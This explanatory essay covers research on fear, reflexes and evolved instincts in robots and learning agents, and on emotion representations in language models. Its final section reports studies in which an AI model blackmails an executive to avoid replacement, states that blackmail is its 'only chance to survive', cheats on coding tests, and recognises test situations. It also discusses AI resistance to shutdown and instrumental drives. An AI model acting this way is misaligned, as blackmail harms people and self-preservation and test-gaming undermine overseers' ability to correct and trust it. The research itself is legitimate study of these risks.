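Another way to protect a learning robot is to give it scripted reflexes. Bertoni did this for a small wheeled robot called Thymio in *Instinct and reflex inspired safety mechanisms for adaptive robots*, a master's thesis at the University of Bologna. The robot adapts by trying variations of its controller as it works, so it is most likely to damage itself when its behaviour is least predictable.

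Bertoni's safety module acts only when it detects a danger, adding its own movement to the controller's. At an edge, the combined movement takes the robot away from the drop. The robot slows down but keeps going near an obstacle, and it also slows down when its motors have run at full speed for so long that they might overheat.

Like any scripted response, these reflexes need no learning, but Bertoni had to think of each danger in advance. They can also be too cautious. The reflex that prevents tilting, for example, stops the robot from climbing a ramp even if its destination is at the top.

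The temperature reflex responds only after the robot has entered an area that is too hot or too cold. Learned fear could make the robot turn back earlier. It would learn from what it had seen just before each reflex, and the reflexes would keep it intact while it collected those examples.

### Fear of what other people might do

Some harm depends on other people's actions. In *An autonomous social robot in fear*, Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs studied this kind of harm with Maggie, a wheeled robot with moving arms and eyelids, a camera, and touch sensors on its body. Like Kismet, Maggie has internal drives, but it learns which actions keep them in balance. Its reward is the change in its wellbeing, and the designers call an increase happiness and a decrease sadness.

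A reward based on averages can hide an occasional serious harm. Suppose a visitor's approach raises a robot's wellbeing by 10 points nine times out of ten, but the tenth time the visitor hits the robot and its wellbeing falls by 20. The average is a gain of 7, so a robot that maximises its average will keep seeking the visitor out. Castro-González and colleagues wanted their robot, Maggie, to recognise such a situation as dangerous despite the good average. Maggie learns which situations expose it to harmful actions by others, and these become its fear releasers, which work like sign stimuli except that the robot acquires them through experience. In these situations, fear becomes the motivation that guides its behaviour.

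Maggie also has to learn how to respond to fear, unlike a rat, which freezes without learning to. Its designers built in the internal state and the definition of harm, but left the robot to learn what triggers fear and what action to take. They also chose settings that gave it a "personality" suited to testing fear.

The researchers compared Maggie's behaviour with and without fear in a laboratory containing people and objects. They report that the robot learned the kinds of fear behaviour seen in animals. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but Braitenberg's vehicles show how easily an observer can see an animal's fear in a machine. A reduction in the harm the robot suffered would be stronger evidence that fear was useful.

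Castro-González and colleagues compare Maggie's fear to a phobia of flying, in which people are terrified of a very unlikely crash that they can't prevent. This is an odd model for a mechanism meant to be useful, since many people with the phobia would be glad to lose it. In the example above, a robot that avoided the visitor would give up 90 points in every ten visits to save 20. Whether it does so depends on how the designers score harm. Avoiding the visitor would be sensible if the blow might break the robot beyond repair, but excessive if it only scratched the paint.

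An earlier simulated robot, by Herrera and Moffat, judged objects by its own average speed near them. It moved fast when a predator chased it, so it treated objects as bad if it usually moved fast near them. A robot like this could learn to fear a harmless object if it often passed that object quickly for other reasons.

### Changing a robot's priorities

In Lipton's and Sanchez's methods, the fear signal affects behaviour only through training. An engineer could delete the fear network afterwards and the agent would choose the same actions, because the penalties have already shaped its policy. It would still avoid the edge of the hill, but it would have no separate estimate of danger that rose as it got closer.

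In *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation*, Usai and Rizzo (2025) build on model predictive control, in which a robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first movement of the best-scoring plan, and plans again. The score combines several aims, such as reaching a target and avoiding obstacles. Usai and Rizzo add a learning agent that takes in filtered data about the surroundings and adjusts how much each aim counts while the robot is moving.

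For instance, a simplified planner might score each path as its length plus w/d, where d is the path's closest distance to a hazard and w is the weight given to safety, and then choose the path with the lowest score. Suppose one path is 10 metres long and passes half a metre from the hazard, and another is 14 metres long and stays 3 metres away. With w at 1, the scores are 12 and about 14.3, so the robot takes the short path. If the learned part raises w to 5, the planning method stays the same, but the scores become 20 and about 15.7, so the robot takes the long path.

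The researchers compared their controller in simulation with standard predictive controllers and with artificial potential fields, a method in which the target attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. The simulations included fixed and moving obstacles with different levels of risk. The researchers report that their controller adapted and generalised better and needed less computation. PoliTO's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment* (2025), an account from their university in Turin, reports that in a scenario with several kinds of moving hazard, the robot with the fear response stayed about 3.1 metres away from dangerous objects, while two conventional designs came within 30 and 80 centimetres.

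Keeping a greater distance isn't always better, because a robot that needs 3 metres of clearance can't pass a hazard in a corridor 2 metres wide. A conventional planner with a high fixed weight on safety might also keep its distance, so the figures alone can't show that the learned part judges danger better. Comparing how closely the robot approaches harmless and dangerous objects would be more informative, since a robot that kept equally far from both would be overcautious rather than good at judging risk. The simulations included both kinds of object, according to the news site GovTech.

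The designers still had to supply the planner, its list of aims and a reward to train the learned part. Usai told PoliTO that the controller is very reactive and suits quick, short-term decisions. The team is now working on a slower counterpart for longer-term decisions.

### Fear of traffic that hasn't moved yet

The danger a driver faces often depends on what someone else is about to do. A car waiting at a junction, for example, is dangerous only if it pulls out. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier driving systems for attaching a fixed penalty to each state, which can lead them to choose similar actions whether the car stays or pulls out.

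A driving program from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore subtracts a fear term from the value of each action. NTU (2024) reports that the program had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations, and avoided collisions better than human drivers when a vehicle suddenly cut in. Rong and colleagues object that the fear term depends on the current state and not on what might follow from an action.

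Brain-SAD records the distance, direction, speed and heading of each neighbouring vehicle, then simulates how the traffic could develop over the next few steps. It calculates fear from this simulation. If fear is mild, a long-term policy handles ordinary driving, with a penalty on risky actions. If fear is strong, a short-term policy takes over and restricts the car to actions it calculates to be safe, such as braking. Rong and colleagues report that the system succeeded more often than existing methods, finished its tasks sooner and recovered from collisions faster.

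Prediction makes fear more flexible, but it also allows new kinds of error. If the simulation treated every waiting car as about to pull out, the vehicle might brake at every junction and be hit from behind. The designers set how far ahead the system looks and which two kinds of policy it can use, and the system learns when to switch between them.

### Why a fear may never fade

An animal's learned fear usually weakens if the animal repeatedly encounters the feared thing without being harmed, a process called extinction. A robot that avoids a place after one bad experience never has those encounters, so it gets no evidence that the place has become safe and may stay away indefinitely. Phobias in people can persist for the same reason.

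Making fear fade with time would be easy, but the robot might then forget real dangers, as the deep Q-network forgot the edge of the hill. A robot may go a year without an accident at an edge because it stayed away or because someone put up a fence, and its accident record would be the same either way. To find out whether the edge is still dangerous, the robot has to go back and look, preferably with someone there to catch it.

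The robot also gives up rewards when it is cautious. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, identifies a trade-off between safety and efficiency when a learner combines several estimates of value. Curiosity might offset some of this loss by making unfamiliar places worth visiting. *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (2025) combines fear with curiosity and reports faster learning and higher success rates in simulated and real environments. But curiosity about new places wouldn't necessarily send a robot back to a place it had learned to avoid.

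### Does the comparison with the brain explain anything?

Lipton and colleagues describe intrinsic fear as a form of reward shaping, the general term for adding to a reward to guide learning. Their method would work the same way without the word "fear", and understanding and using the formula requires no knowledge of the amygdala.

Usai and Rizzo make a more detailed comparison, in which their filter corresponds to the thalamus, their learning agent to the amygdala, and their planner to the brainstem and cerebellum. Together, these parts imitate the brain's proposed low road. The comparison may have helped them think of the design, but it doesn't explain why the design works. A learned adjustment to a planner's priorities could be useful even if the low road played little part in human fear. Robertson, whose own robot architecture borrows from the brain's fear circuit, doubts that copying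 its fast and slow visual pathways would benefit a robot. Animals may need a shortcut because nerves are slow, and a computer doesn't have the same delays.

Biology has been more useful for suggesting what machines could learn from. Robertson describes how a person bitten by a dog can look back over the preceding moments and learn that bared teeth and growling are warning signs. Lipton and colleagues' program does much the same when it stores the states that came before a catastrophe. Social animals gave Sanchez and colleagues the idea that a learner can use examples of danger from others. Researchers can test both ideas without deciding whether the machine's fear resembles an animal's.

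The comparison is more useful when the aim is to understand the brain. In *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) trained an image-recognition network to rate how pleasant or unpleasant pictures were, and gave it a shortcut from early visual processing to the part that produced the rating. They then showed it striped patterns alongside photographs, always pairing stripes at one angle with unpleasant photographs and stripes at another angle with pleasant ones. When they later showed the stripes alone, the network's ratings reflected these pairings, and the learning extended to patterns it had not seen in training. The researchers compared these results with data from people, which could have contradicted their model.

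Their network only rates pictures, however, and does not have to avoid danger. For a robot, the practical question is whether the brain-inspired part works better than a simpler penalty that uses the same information. Researchers could test Usai and Rizzo's design against a planner with fixed priorities, tuned to keep the same distance from hazards. If the learned version reached its target sooner with no more collisions, they would have shown that it was useful.

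## Instincts produced by simulated evolution and development

The learning agents described so far relied on their designers to specify what they couldn't work out alone, such as which events count as catastrophes and which variables count as needs. In animals, natural selection filled this role. Engineers can imitate it with two nested searches. The outer search changes what each individual starts with from one generation to the next, while the inner search lets each individual learn within its lifetime.

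```
create a population of random genomes
repeat for many generations:                     # outer loop
    for each genome:
        build an agent from the genome
        repeat until the agent's lifetime ends:  # inner loop
            act, observe the result, adjust the policy
        fitness = score for the agent's performance
        discard what the agent learned
    select the genomes with the highest fitness
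    copy them with small random changes
```

A genome here is a list of numbers, and fitness is a score that stands in for an animal's success at reproducing. Discarding what the agent learned makes the scheme resemble biology, since children don't inherit skills their parents learned. A program can instead copy learned changes back into the genome, which researchers call Lamarckian inheritance after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) cites an analysis that identified settings in which evolution works better without the copying.

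Simulations can divide the shaping of an agent's behavior between evolution and learning in many ways. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), evolution determines which parts of an agent's neural network connect, and reinforcement learning adjusts the strength of those connections during the agent's life. Other researchers have looked for an inherited reward function, a starting point that makes learning easier, a module that blocks dangerous actions, or a compact rule for wiring a network.

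### A reward for drinking

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested whether rewarding something other than fitness could produce fitter agents than rewarding fitness itself. They put simulated agents in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between worlds but stayed the same throughout an agent's life.

An agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and a meal satisfied it for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step, so an agent had to keep leaving the food to drink.

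The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Agents learned under each one for 75,000 steps. This reward function produced the highest fitness:

| Agent's state | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

When a hungry agent drinks, its reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01, although drinking does not improve its fitness. After a meal, an agent gets a higher reward if it is thirsty than if it is not. This looks strange, but agents were so rarely in either state that it probably mattered little.

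All the reward functions that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that agents spent too little time eating.

An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that drinking makes later meals possible. But it would have to connect a drink with a meal several moves later, whereas a thirst penalty gives it feedback as soon as it drinks. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) argues more generally that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with limited abilities.

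In this experiment, the reward function reflected the fact that thirst prevents eating, which was true in every world, and each agent learned where its own water was. Monkeys' fear of snakes is similarly partly inherited and partly learned.

Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on their list instead of simulating evolution. This was feasible only because hunger and thirst were yes-or-no variables the designers had supplied. It is much harder to specify a reward for something an agent must first learn to recognise.

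### How learning can make evolution easier

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning can guide evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) demonstrated this Baldwin effect in a simulation. Each organism had a network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them was useful. Having 19 of the 20 right was no better than having none, so evolution alone could find the useful arrangement among the 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities only by luck.

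Each connection had its own gene, which could be right, wrong or undecided. An organism with a wrong gene could never succeed. If its genes were all right or undecided, it could try random settings for the undecided connections until it found the useful arrangement, and then keep it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that each generation had 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 tries each, and that those that succeeded sooner were more likely to become parents. At the start, each gene had a 50% chance of being undecided and a 25% chance of being wrong, so only about three organisms in a thousand would have had no wrong genes.

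For those few, the chance of success depended on how much they had left to learn:

| Undecided connections | Average tries needed | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | Almost certain |
| 2 | 4 | Almost certain |

Each additional right gene halves the number of tries an organism needs, so selection can favour partly correct organisms that would be useless without learning. The wrong genes disappeared after about 20 generations, or roughly 20,000 organisms, far fewer than a million. Without learning, evolution never solved the problem.

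However, evolution left about 45% of the genes undecided rather than making the whole network innate. An organism with two undecided connections needs only about four of its thousand tries to set them correctly, so fixing them in the genome would bring almost no benefit. The same reasoning could explain why an animal's instinct leaves some details to experience, but only if the animal can learn them quickly and safely, which a mouse can't do when learning to fear hawks.

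The effect has limits. Hinton and Nowlan point out that an organism must be able to recognise success before learning can help, so evolution has to supply that ability first. The effect also matters much less if partial solutions are useful by themselves, since selection can then improve them without learning. The simulation used a problem that was as hard as possible for evolution, and nobody knows how often real evolution faces such problems.

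*Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) criticises earlier simulations for staying in toy domains and looks for the Baldwin effect in chess-playing agents. It also cites work showing that learning can slow evolution as well as speed it up, because selection acts less strongly against a bad gene when learning can make up for it. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) cautions that having evolution adjust one layer of a network and learning adjust another doesn't by itself demonstrate the Baldwin effect.

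### A module that overrides the learner

Evolution can supply a separate module that protects an agent while it learns, rather than leaving learning to correct bad starting behaviour. Bertoni's wheeled robot had similar safety reflexes, but a person wrote them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) evolved the protective module. "Meta-learning" means improving how a system learns, which the outer evolutionary loop does here.

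Each agent had two neural networks. A policy network learned to reach a target by trial and error, and an "instinct" network stayed fixed throughout the agent's life. For each direction of movement, the instinct network produced an action of its own and a number s between 0 and 1 that determined how much of the policy's action to let through:

final action = s × policy action + (1 − s) × instinct action

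Suppose the policy network outputs a movement of 0.08 units to the right, towards a danger zone, while the instinct network outputs a movement of 0.1 units to the left, and s is 0.25. The final movement is 0.25 × 0.08 − 0.75 × 0.1, or −0.055, so the agent moves left. If s were 1, the policy network would have full control.

The agents moved around a flat area with four danger zones. They could not see the target, so they had to explore and use rewards to find it. In each generation, the program tested 480 agents on four targets, subtracted 10 points for every step in a danger zone, and used the best tenth as parents. It passed on the instinct network and the policy network's starting weights, but discarded what the policy network had learned.

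| Agent | Goal score (closer to 0 is better) | Hazard violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| No evolution | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved pair with the instinct removed | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct network were just as safe, but they did not reach the targets reliably. The instinct helped mainly by letting agents explore enough to learn without entering the danger zones. Without danger zones, the instinct was a disadvantage because evolution took longer to optimise two networks than one.

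Grbic and Risi conclude that the instinct network can steer even an agent with a random policy away from danger. The network more than halved violations, from 75.9 to 33.4, but an animal that ran into danger that often would not survive long. The instinct and policy networks had evolved together, and the instinct network worked well only with a suitable policy.

The instinct network may also have learned to avoid four particular places rather than danger in general. It received the agent's exact position as well as the distance to nearby danger zones, and the zones never moved. A mouse's response to a looming shadow is more general because it works wherever the shadow appears. Moving the zones between lifetimes would have been a simple test of which kind of instinct had evolved.

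Grbic and Risi's next version, described in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021), addressed some of these problems. They dropped the evolutionary loop and trained the instinct network on a single task in which mistakes were acceptable, then used it to protect new, untrained policies on two other tasks with hazards in different places. The network now also received the action the policy was about to take. Its training reward was higher when it left the policy in control, but it received a large penalty if the agent hit a hazard. Without the reward for leaving the policy in control, the network could have kept the agent safe by never letting it do anything.

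On a button-pressing task, agents with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions over 64,500 training attempts, far fewer than agents without it. The agents with the instinct also moved more cautiously, scored slightly lower, and sometimes got stuck when hazards blocked their way. The hazards had to look the same to the agent's sensors in every task, so these results don't show how the instinct would handle an unfamiliar danger.

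### Too many synapses for one genome

These instinct networks were small enough for a genome to list every connection strength. The genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could do this too. The worm has 302 neurons, so there are 302 × 302, or about 91,000, possible connections between them. Its genome has about 100 million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each letter is one of four, which is two bits of information, so the genome can hold about 200 million bits.

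For humans, the arithmetic comes out very differently. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the size of the human genome as about 3.2 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 6.4 billion bits. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and it takes about 34 bits to identify one of them. If each neuron connected to 3,000 others, a list of connections would need:

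10,000,000,000 × 3,000 × 34 ≈ 1,000,000,000,000,000 bits

This is about 160,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if the genome contained nothing else and the list left out connection strengths. The 3,000 is illustrative, but no realistic figure would close the gap. The genome must therefore contain rules for building the brain rather than a complete wiring diagram. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, asked whether such compact rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything.

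The researchers used a small "genomic" network to generate a larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the large network. They trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the trained connection strengths more closely, generated a new large network from it, and repeated the process.

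The large network needed 636,010 numbers to recognise handwritten digits. A genomic network with 1,973 numbers could generate a version of it that identified 94% of digits correctly without further training.

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
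| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would get 10% right on either task. Shuffling the generated connection strengths for the digits reduced accuracy to that level, so the genomic network had captured where the connections went as well as their typical strengths. The method also worked for video games. A network for *BeamRider* played almost perfectly from the start, even with about 3,500-fold compression.

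This is far from the 160,000-fold gap for the human brain. But the researchers calculate that the size of the smallest workable genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might allow much greater compression.

### What carries over to a new task

Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would keep generally useful features and discard details specific to one task. Their results were mixed. A network generated from the rule for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

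A compressed version of a network trained on photographs of things such as cars and cats learned to recognize house numbers in about one pass through the training data, compared with about 20 for a network with random starting weights. An uncompressed copy did equally well but required 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers, the compressed version learned faster than the uncompressed copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, probably because those layers were specific to the original photographs.

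With ordinary training, a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah often earned its reward for forward speed by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. A network compressed about fivefold ran normally from its first attempt. The researchers then increased gravity by 50%, which they compare to an animal's body growing. The compressed network ran badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than the full network, whose tumbling and sliding no longer worked.

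In the photograph experiments, the compressed network started at a higher level when it returned to its original task but then improved at the same rate as any other network. So an innate head start doesn't necessarily make an animal or a machine a faster learner.

Shuvaev and colleagues' method is inspired by evolution but doesn't simulate it. They use what each large network has learned to adjust the genome directly, which they acknowledge is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) avoids this by using a genetic algorithm for evolution and a separate learning step within each lifetime. It found that evolved starting networks learned faster.

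Other researchers have changed the genomic rule. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that stores a range of probable strengths for each connection instead of a single value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the idea to networks made of modules, which evolution could duplicate and adapt to new uses.

### A robot that loses a leg

An inherited starting point is also useful to an animal whose body suddenly changes. A dog that loses a leg soon finds a way to hobble. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage as quickly. The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined how it walked. Trying random combinations of those numbers after the robot was damaged would have taken far too long.

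The researchers did most of the work before the robot was damaged. They classified ways of walking by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, using five levels for each of the six legs, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A program then simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and kept the fastest one it found for each combination. The resulting map contained about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

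When the real robot slowed down, it tried the most promising gait on the map and measured its speed. If the gait failed, the program lowered its prediction for that gait and for similar ones. A few failures with gaits that relied on a missing leg could therefore rule out thousands of others. The search stopped when the robot found a gait faster than 90% of the best speed still predicted on the map. The robot did not need to identify which leg was damaged.

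| Damage | Speed with a standard gait (m/s) | Median speed after recovery (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The robot typically recovered in 66 seconds, after eight tries. With one shortened leg, it could walk as fast as an undamaged robot using the standard gait, which moved at 0.24 metres per second. The map was essential, because the same kind of search found no working gaits without it. The method also let a robot arm with broken or misaligned joints drop a ball into a bin, usually after less than 30 seconds of practice.

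Later methods have built on this map. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes one that also learns a model of how the damaged robot moves and uses it to plan ahead.

Christoph Adami (2015) discussed the experiment in *Nature* under the title "Artificial intelligence: Robots with instincts". The word "instincts" fits in one respect, since every robot of the same design can start with the same map before it has ever walked. But the map doesn't contain a ready-made response to losing a leg. It is closer to a monkey's readiness to learn about snakes, because it makes some discoveries much easier than others.

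The robot also isn't protecting itself. The program searches for another gait because the robot has slowed down, and the designers chose speed as the measure of performance. If the fastest gait strained a cracked leg until it broke, that gait's score wouldn't fall until the robot slowed down.

### Growing a network

An animal's brain has to work while it is still growing. Shuvaev's genomic network leaves out most of development because it produces the finished network in one step. Some researchers have evolved rules for growth instead. In *MorphoNAS* (2025), simulated chemicals spread across a grid of cells, and thresholds in the genome determine when a cell divides, becomes a neuron or sends out a connection. One evolved genome grew a network with 31 neurons and 87 connections, matching the structure the researchers had specified, though such a network doesn't necessarily do anything useful.

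*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) similarly grew each controller from a single cell and let its connections change with use. Across 50,000 networks, the effect of this learning depended mainly on how well its settings suited the network's structure, so the same learning rule can't be expected to help every network a genome might grow.

*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) comes closer to the problem a young animal faces. A single evolved program generated a network's connections at each stage of growth, and the network could still use vision to guide movement throughout. But the researchers set the path of growth in advance, so they did not show how evolution could produce that path.

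### Bodies, senses and caregivers

The agents' networks grow in these experiments, but their bodies mostly stay the same for life, whereas a baby's body and brain change together. HalfCheetah's heavier gravity and the six-legged robot's missing leg do change what a body can do, but all at once, while a child grows over years.

In developmental robotics, researchers build robots to acquire abilities in stages, as children do. They can hold most of a robot's joints still at first and free them as its control improves, which imitates one effect of a maturing body without making the robot grow. They can also start with blurred camera images and sharpen them later. Beginning with less detail may make early learning easier, but the engineer has to choose the schedule for these changes.

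Animals' senses and movements mature on a schedule that affects what they can learn at each age, as babies' wariness of heights illustrates. If simulated evolution could adjust this schedule, researchers could test whether a particular order of development is useful or just a consequence of how bodies grow.

Singh and colleagues gave some agents a simple kind of childhood. In a second simulated world, boxes contained food only during the second half of each agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding even while they were empty, so agents with it spent the first half opening boxes and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning to open boxes at that point. This suggests why evolution might favour play, although these agents' ability to see and move did not improve as they aged.

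None of these simulated worlds contains a parent, but Houghton's simulation comes closest to showing the effect that help from others might have. He put agents into groups of four and counted a group as successful if, for each of 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes per agent rose quickly to 16 and then much more slowly, because groups of such agents already succeeded 97% of the time. Animals that can rely on others may therefore face less pressure to have every ability themselves. But Houghton's agents were equals that made up for each other's missing genes, whereas a parent gives far more help than a baby can return.

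These simulations also can't produce anything like a baby's cry, because they have no caregiver to respond. To evolve one, researchers would need to simulate helpless young and adults that could feed or protect them at some disadvantage to themselves. The adults' tendency to respond would have to evolve along with the cry, and the young might also evolve a tendency to exaggerate. Kismet had a human caregiver but no offspring to inherit a more effective expression of distress.

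## Fear and distress in language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a program feeds it an enormous amount of mostly human writing and adjusts it to assign a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Unlike the evolved agents, the model is not scored on staying out of danger.

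A language model can still produce a plea. If a passage begins "The ice cracked under her feet, and she", a model that gives "screamed" a higher probability than "yawned" will usually predict the next word better than one that does the reverse. Tracking who is in danger and what frightened people tend to do helps a model predict text across millions of stories, news reports and forum posts. A model that can continue a story about a skater can also continue one about a computer that is about to lose its memory.

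Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to write the replies of a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compare the model to an author writing about someone in a novel. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model falls back on what it learned about people. The assistant can therefore show distress without being told to, unlike the characters in *Spook the Machine*, whose designers assigned them phobias by prompt.

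### Imitation, reasoning and later training

Imitation is the simplest explanation of a model's plea, since people in human writing usually try to stay alive. But a model might also protect itself because survival helps it reach a goal. Stephen Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in general in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A robot built only to play chess has a reason to resist being turned off, because then it couldn't play chess. Researchers call such tendencies instrumental drives. Hunger is different because it makes an animal want food whatever else it is doing. The chess robot values survival only as a means to play chess, so it should stop resisting if another robot will play its games equally well.

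A third possible source is post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. If models earned higher scores when they kept working through obstacles, training could strengthen a general preference for continuing, which might persist even where continuing served no purpose. Developers may also reward models for talking about their own situation in a certain way. Researchers have reported AI systems that resist shutdown, but this behaviour alone is consistent with all three explanations.

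| Possible source | Test | Expected result if this source matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Keep the danger the same but change the kind of story the prompt resembles | The behaviour changes with the story |
| Reasoning about a goal | Let the task succeed whether or not the model keeps running | The behaviour disappears |
| Later training | Compare the same model before and after that training | The behaviour appears or grows stronger afterwards |

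The sources can also combine. A model could learn from human writing to reason that survival is useful, and post-training could then reward that reasoning. A model's written explanation can't show which source produced its behavior, because a model that writes "I must survive to finish my task" might be reasoning about its goal or imitating a character in a novel.

### How to find "afraid" in a network

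Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model the company released in September 2025. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "afraid", "desperate" and "calm". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers told it not to use the word or a direct synonym, so it had to convey fear, for example, through what a character did, said or noticed.

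As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and called the difference an emotion vector. If a layer produced only three numbers, and they averaged (5, 2, 7) in stories about fear and (3, 2, 4) across all the emotions, the fear vector would be (2, 0, 3). The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations.

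They then checked whether the vectors tracked meaning rather than particular words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Two versions of the message differed only in the dose, 1,000 milligrams or a life-threatening 8,000. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, even though the user sounded cheerful. This response depended on the meaning of a number in a sentence, whereas a mouse flees a dark disc because of its shape and movement.

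*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports similar emotion vectors in models that interpret images, including Qwen3-VL. Adding these vectors changed the model's judgement of the emotion in 47% of the test images on average, but its judgement of gender in only 2%. The fear and anger vectors also shifted its judgements from "safe" towards "dangerous". Vectors derived from text and from images had similar effects. The tests involved judging images and did not measure self-protection.

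### What happened when researchers added desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's internal activity, or subtracting them, as it worked. This technique is called steering. In one test, the model played an assistant at a company and read in emails that a new AI system would soon replace it. It also learned that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it tried to blackmail him. For the results in the table, the amount added or subtracted was 5% of the typical size of the model's internal activity.

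| Change to the model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

With "desperate" added, one response included the conclusion that blackmail was the assistant's "only chance to survive". Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend only on whether an emotion was unpleasant. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the resulting responses contained few moral doubts. Adding a little anger also increased it, but adding a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

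The researchers ran this test on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version too often identified the situation as a test. The rates therefore don't indicate how the released model would behave in a real office. Steering also shows the effect of artificially strengthening a vector, but not how often the vector reaches that strength on its own. The "desperate" vector did tend to be more active on prompts that produced more blackmail, but the researchers compared only six versions of the prompt.

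The "desperate" vector also affected behavior when the model's survival was not at stake. In seven programming tasks, the model had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could satisfy. As the researchers moved from subtracting the vector to adding it, at twice the strength used in the table, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The vector seems to make the model more willing to take extreme measures under pressure, as a desperate person might, and its effect isn't specific to threats to survival.

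In one of these tasks, adding "desperate" made the model cheat without any sign of emotion in its writing. The Nao robot's scripted plea, by contrast, expressed fear without any internal estimate of danger. Someone who judges a language model's state only by its words could therefore miss a state that is present or infer one that is absent.

### Before and after post-training

The researchers also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its version from before post-training. The emotion vectors had broadly similar activity in both, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The vectors also applied to any character, whether the assistant, the user or someone in a story. Both findings suggest that the model acquired most of its ability to represent emotions by learning to predict human writing.

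Post-training changed how the model used these vectors. When the researchers asked how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic might withdraw it, the model before post-training replied that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The post-trained model replied that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Its "brooding" vector was more active than before, and its "cheerful" vector was less active.

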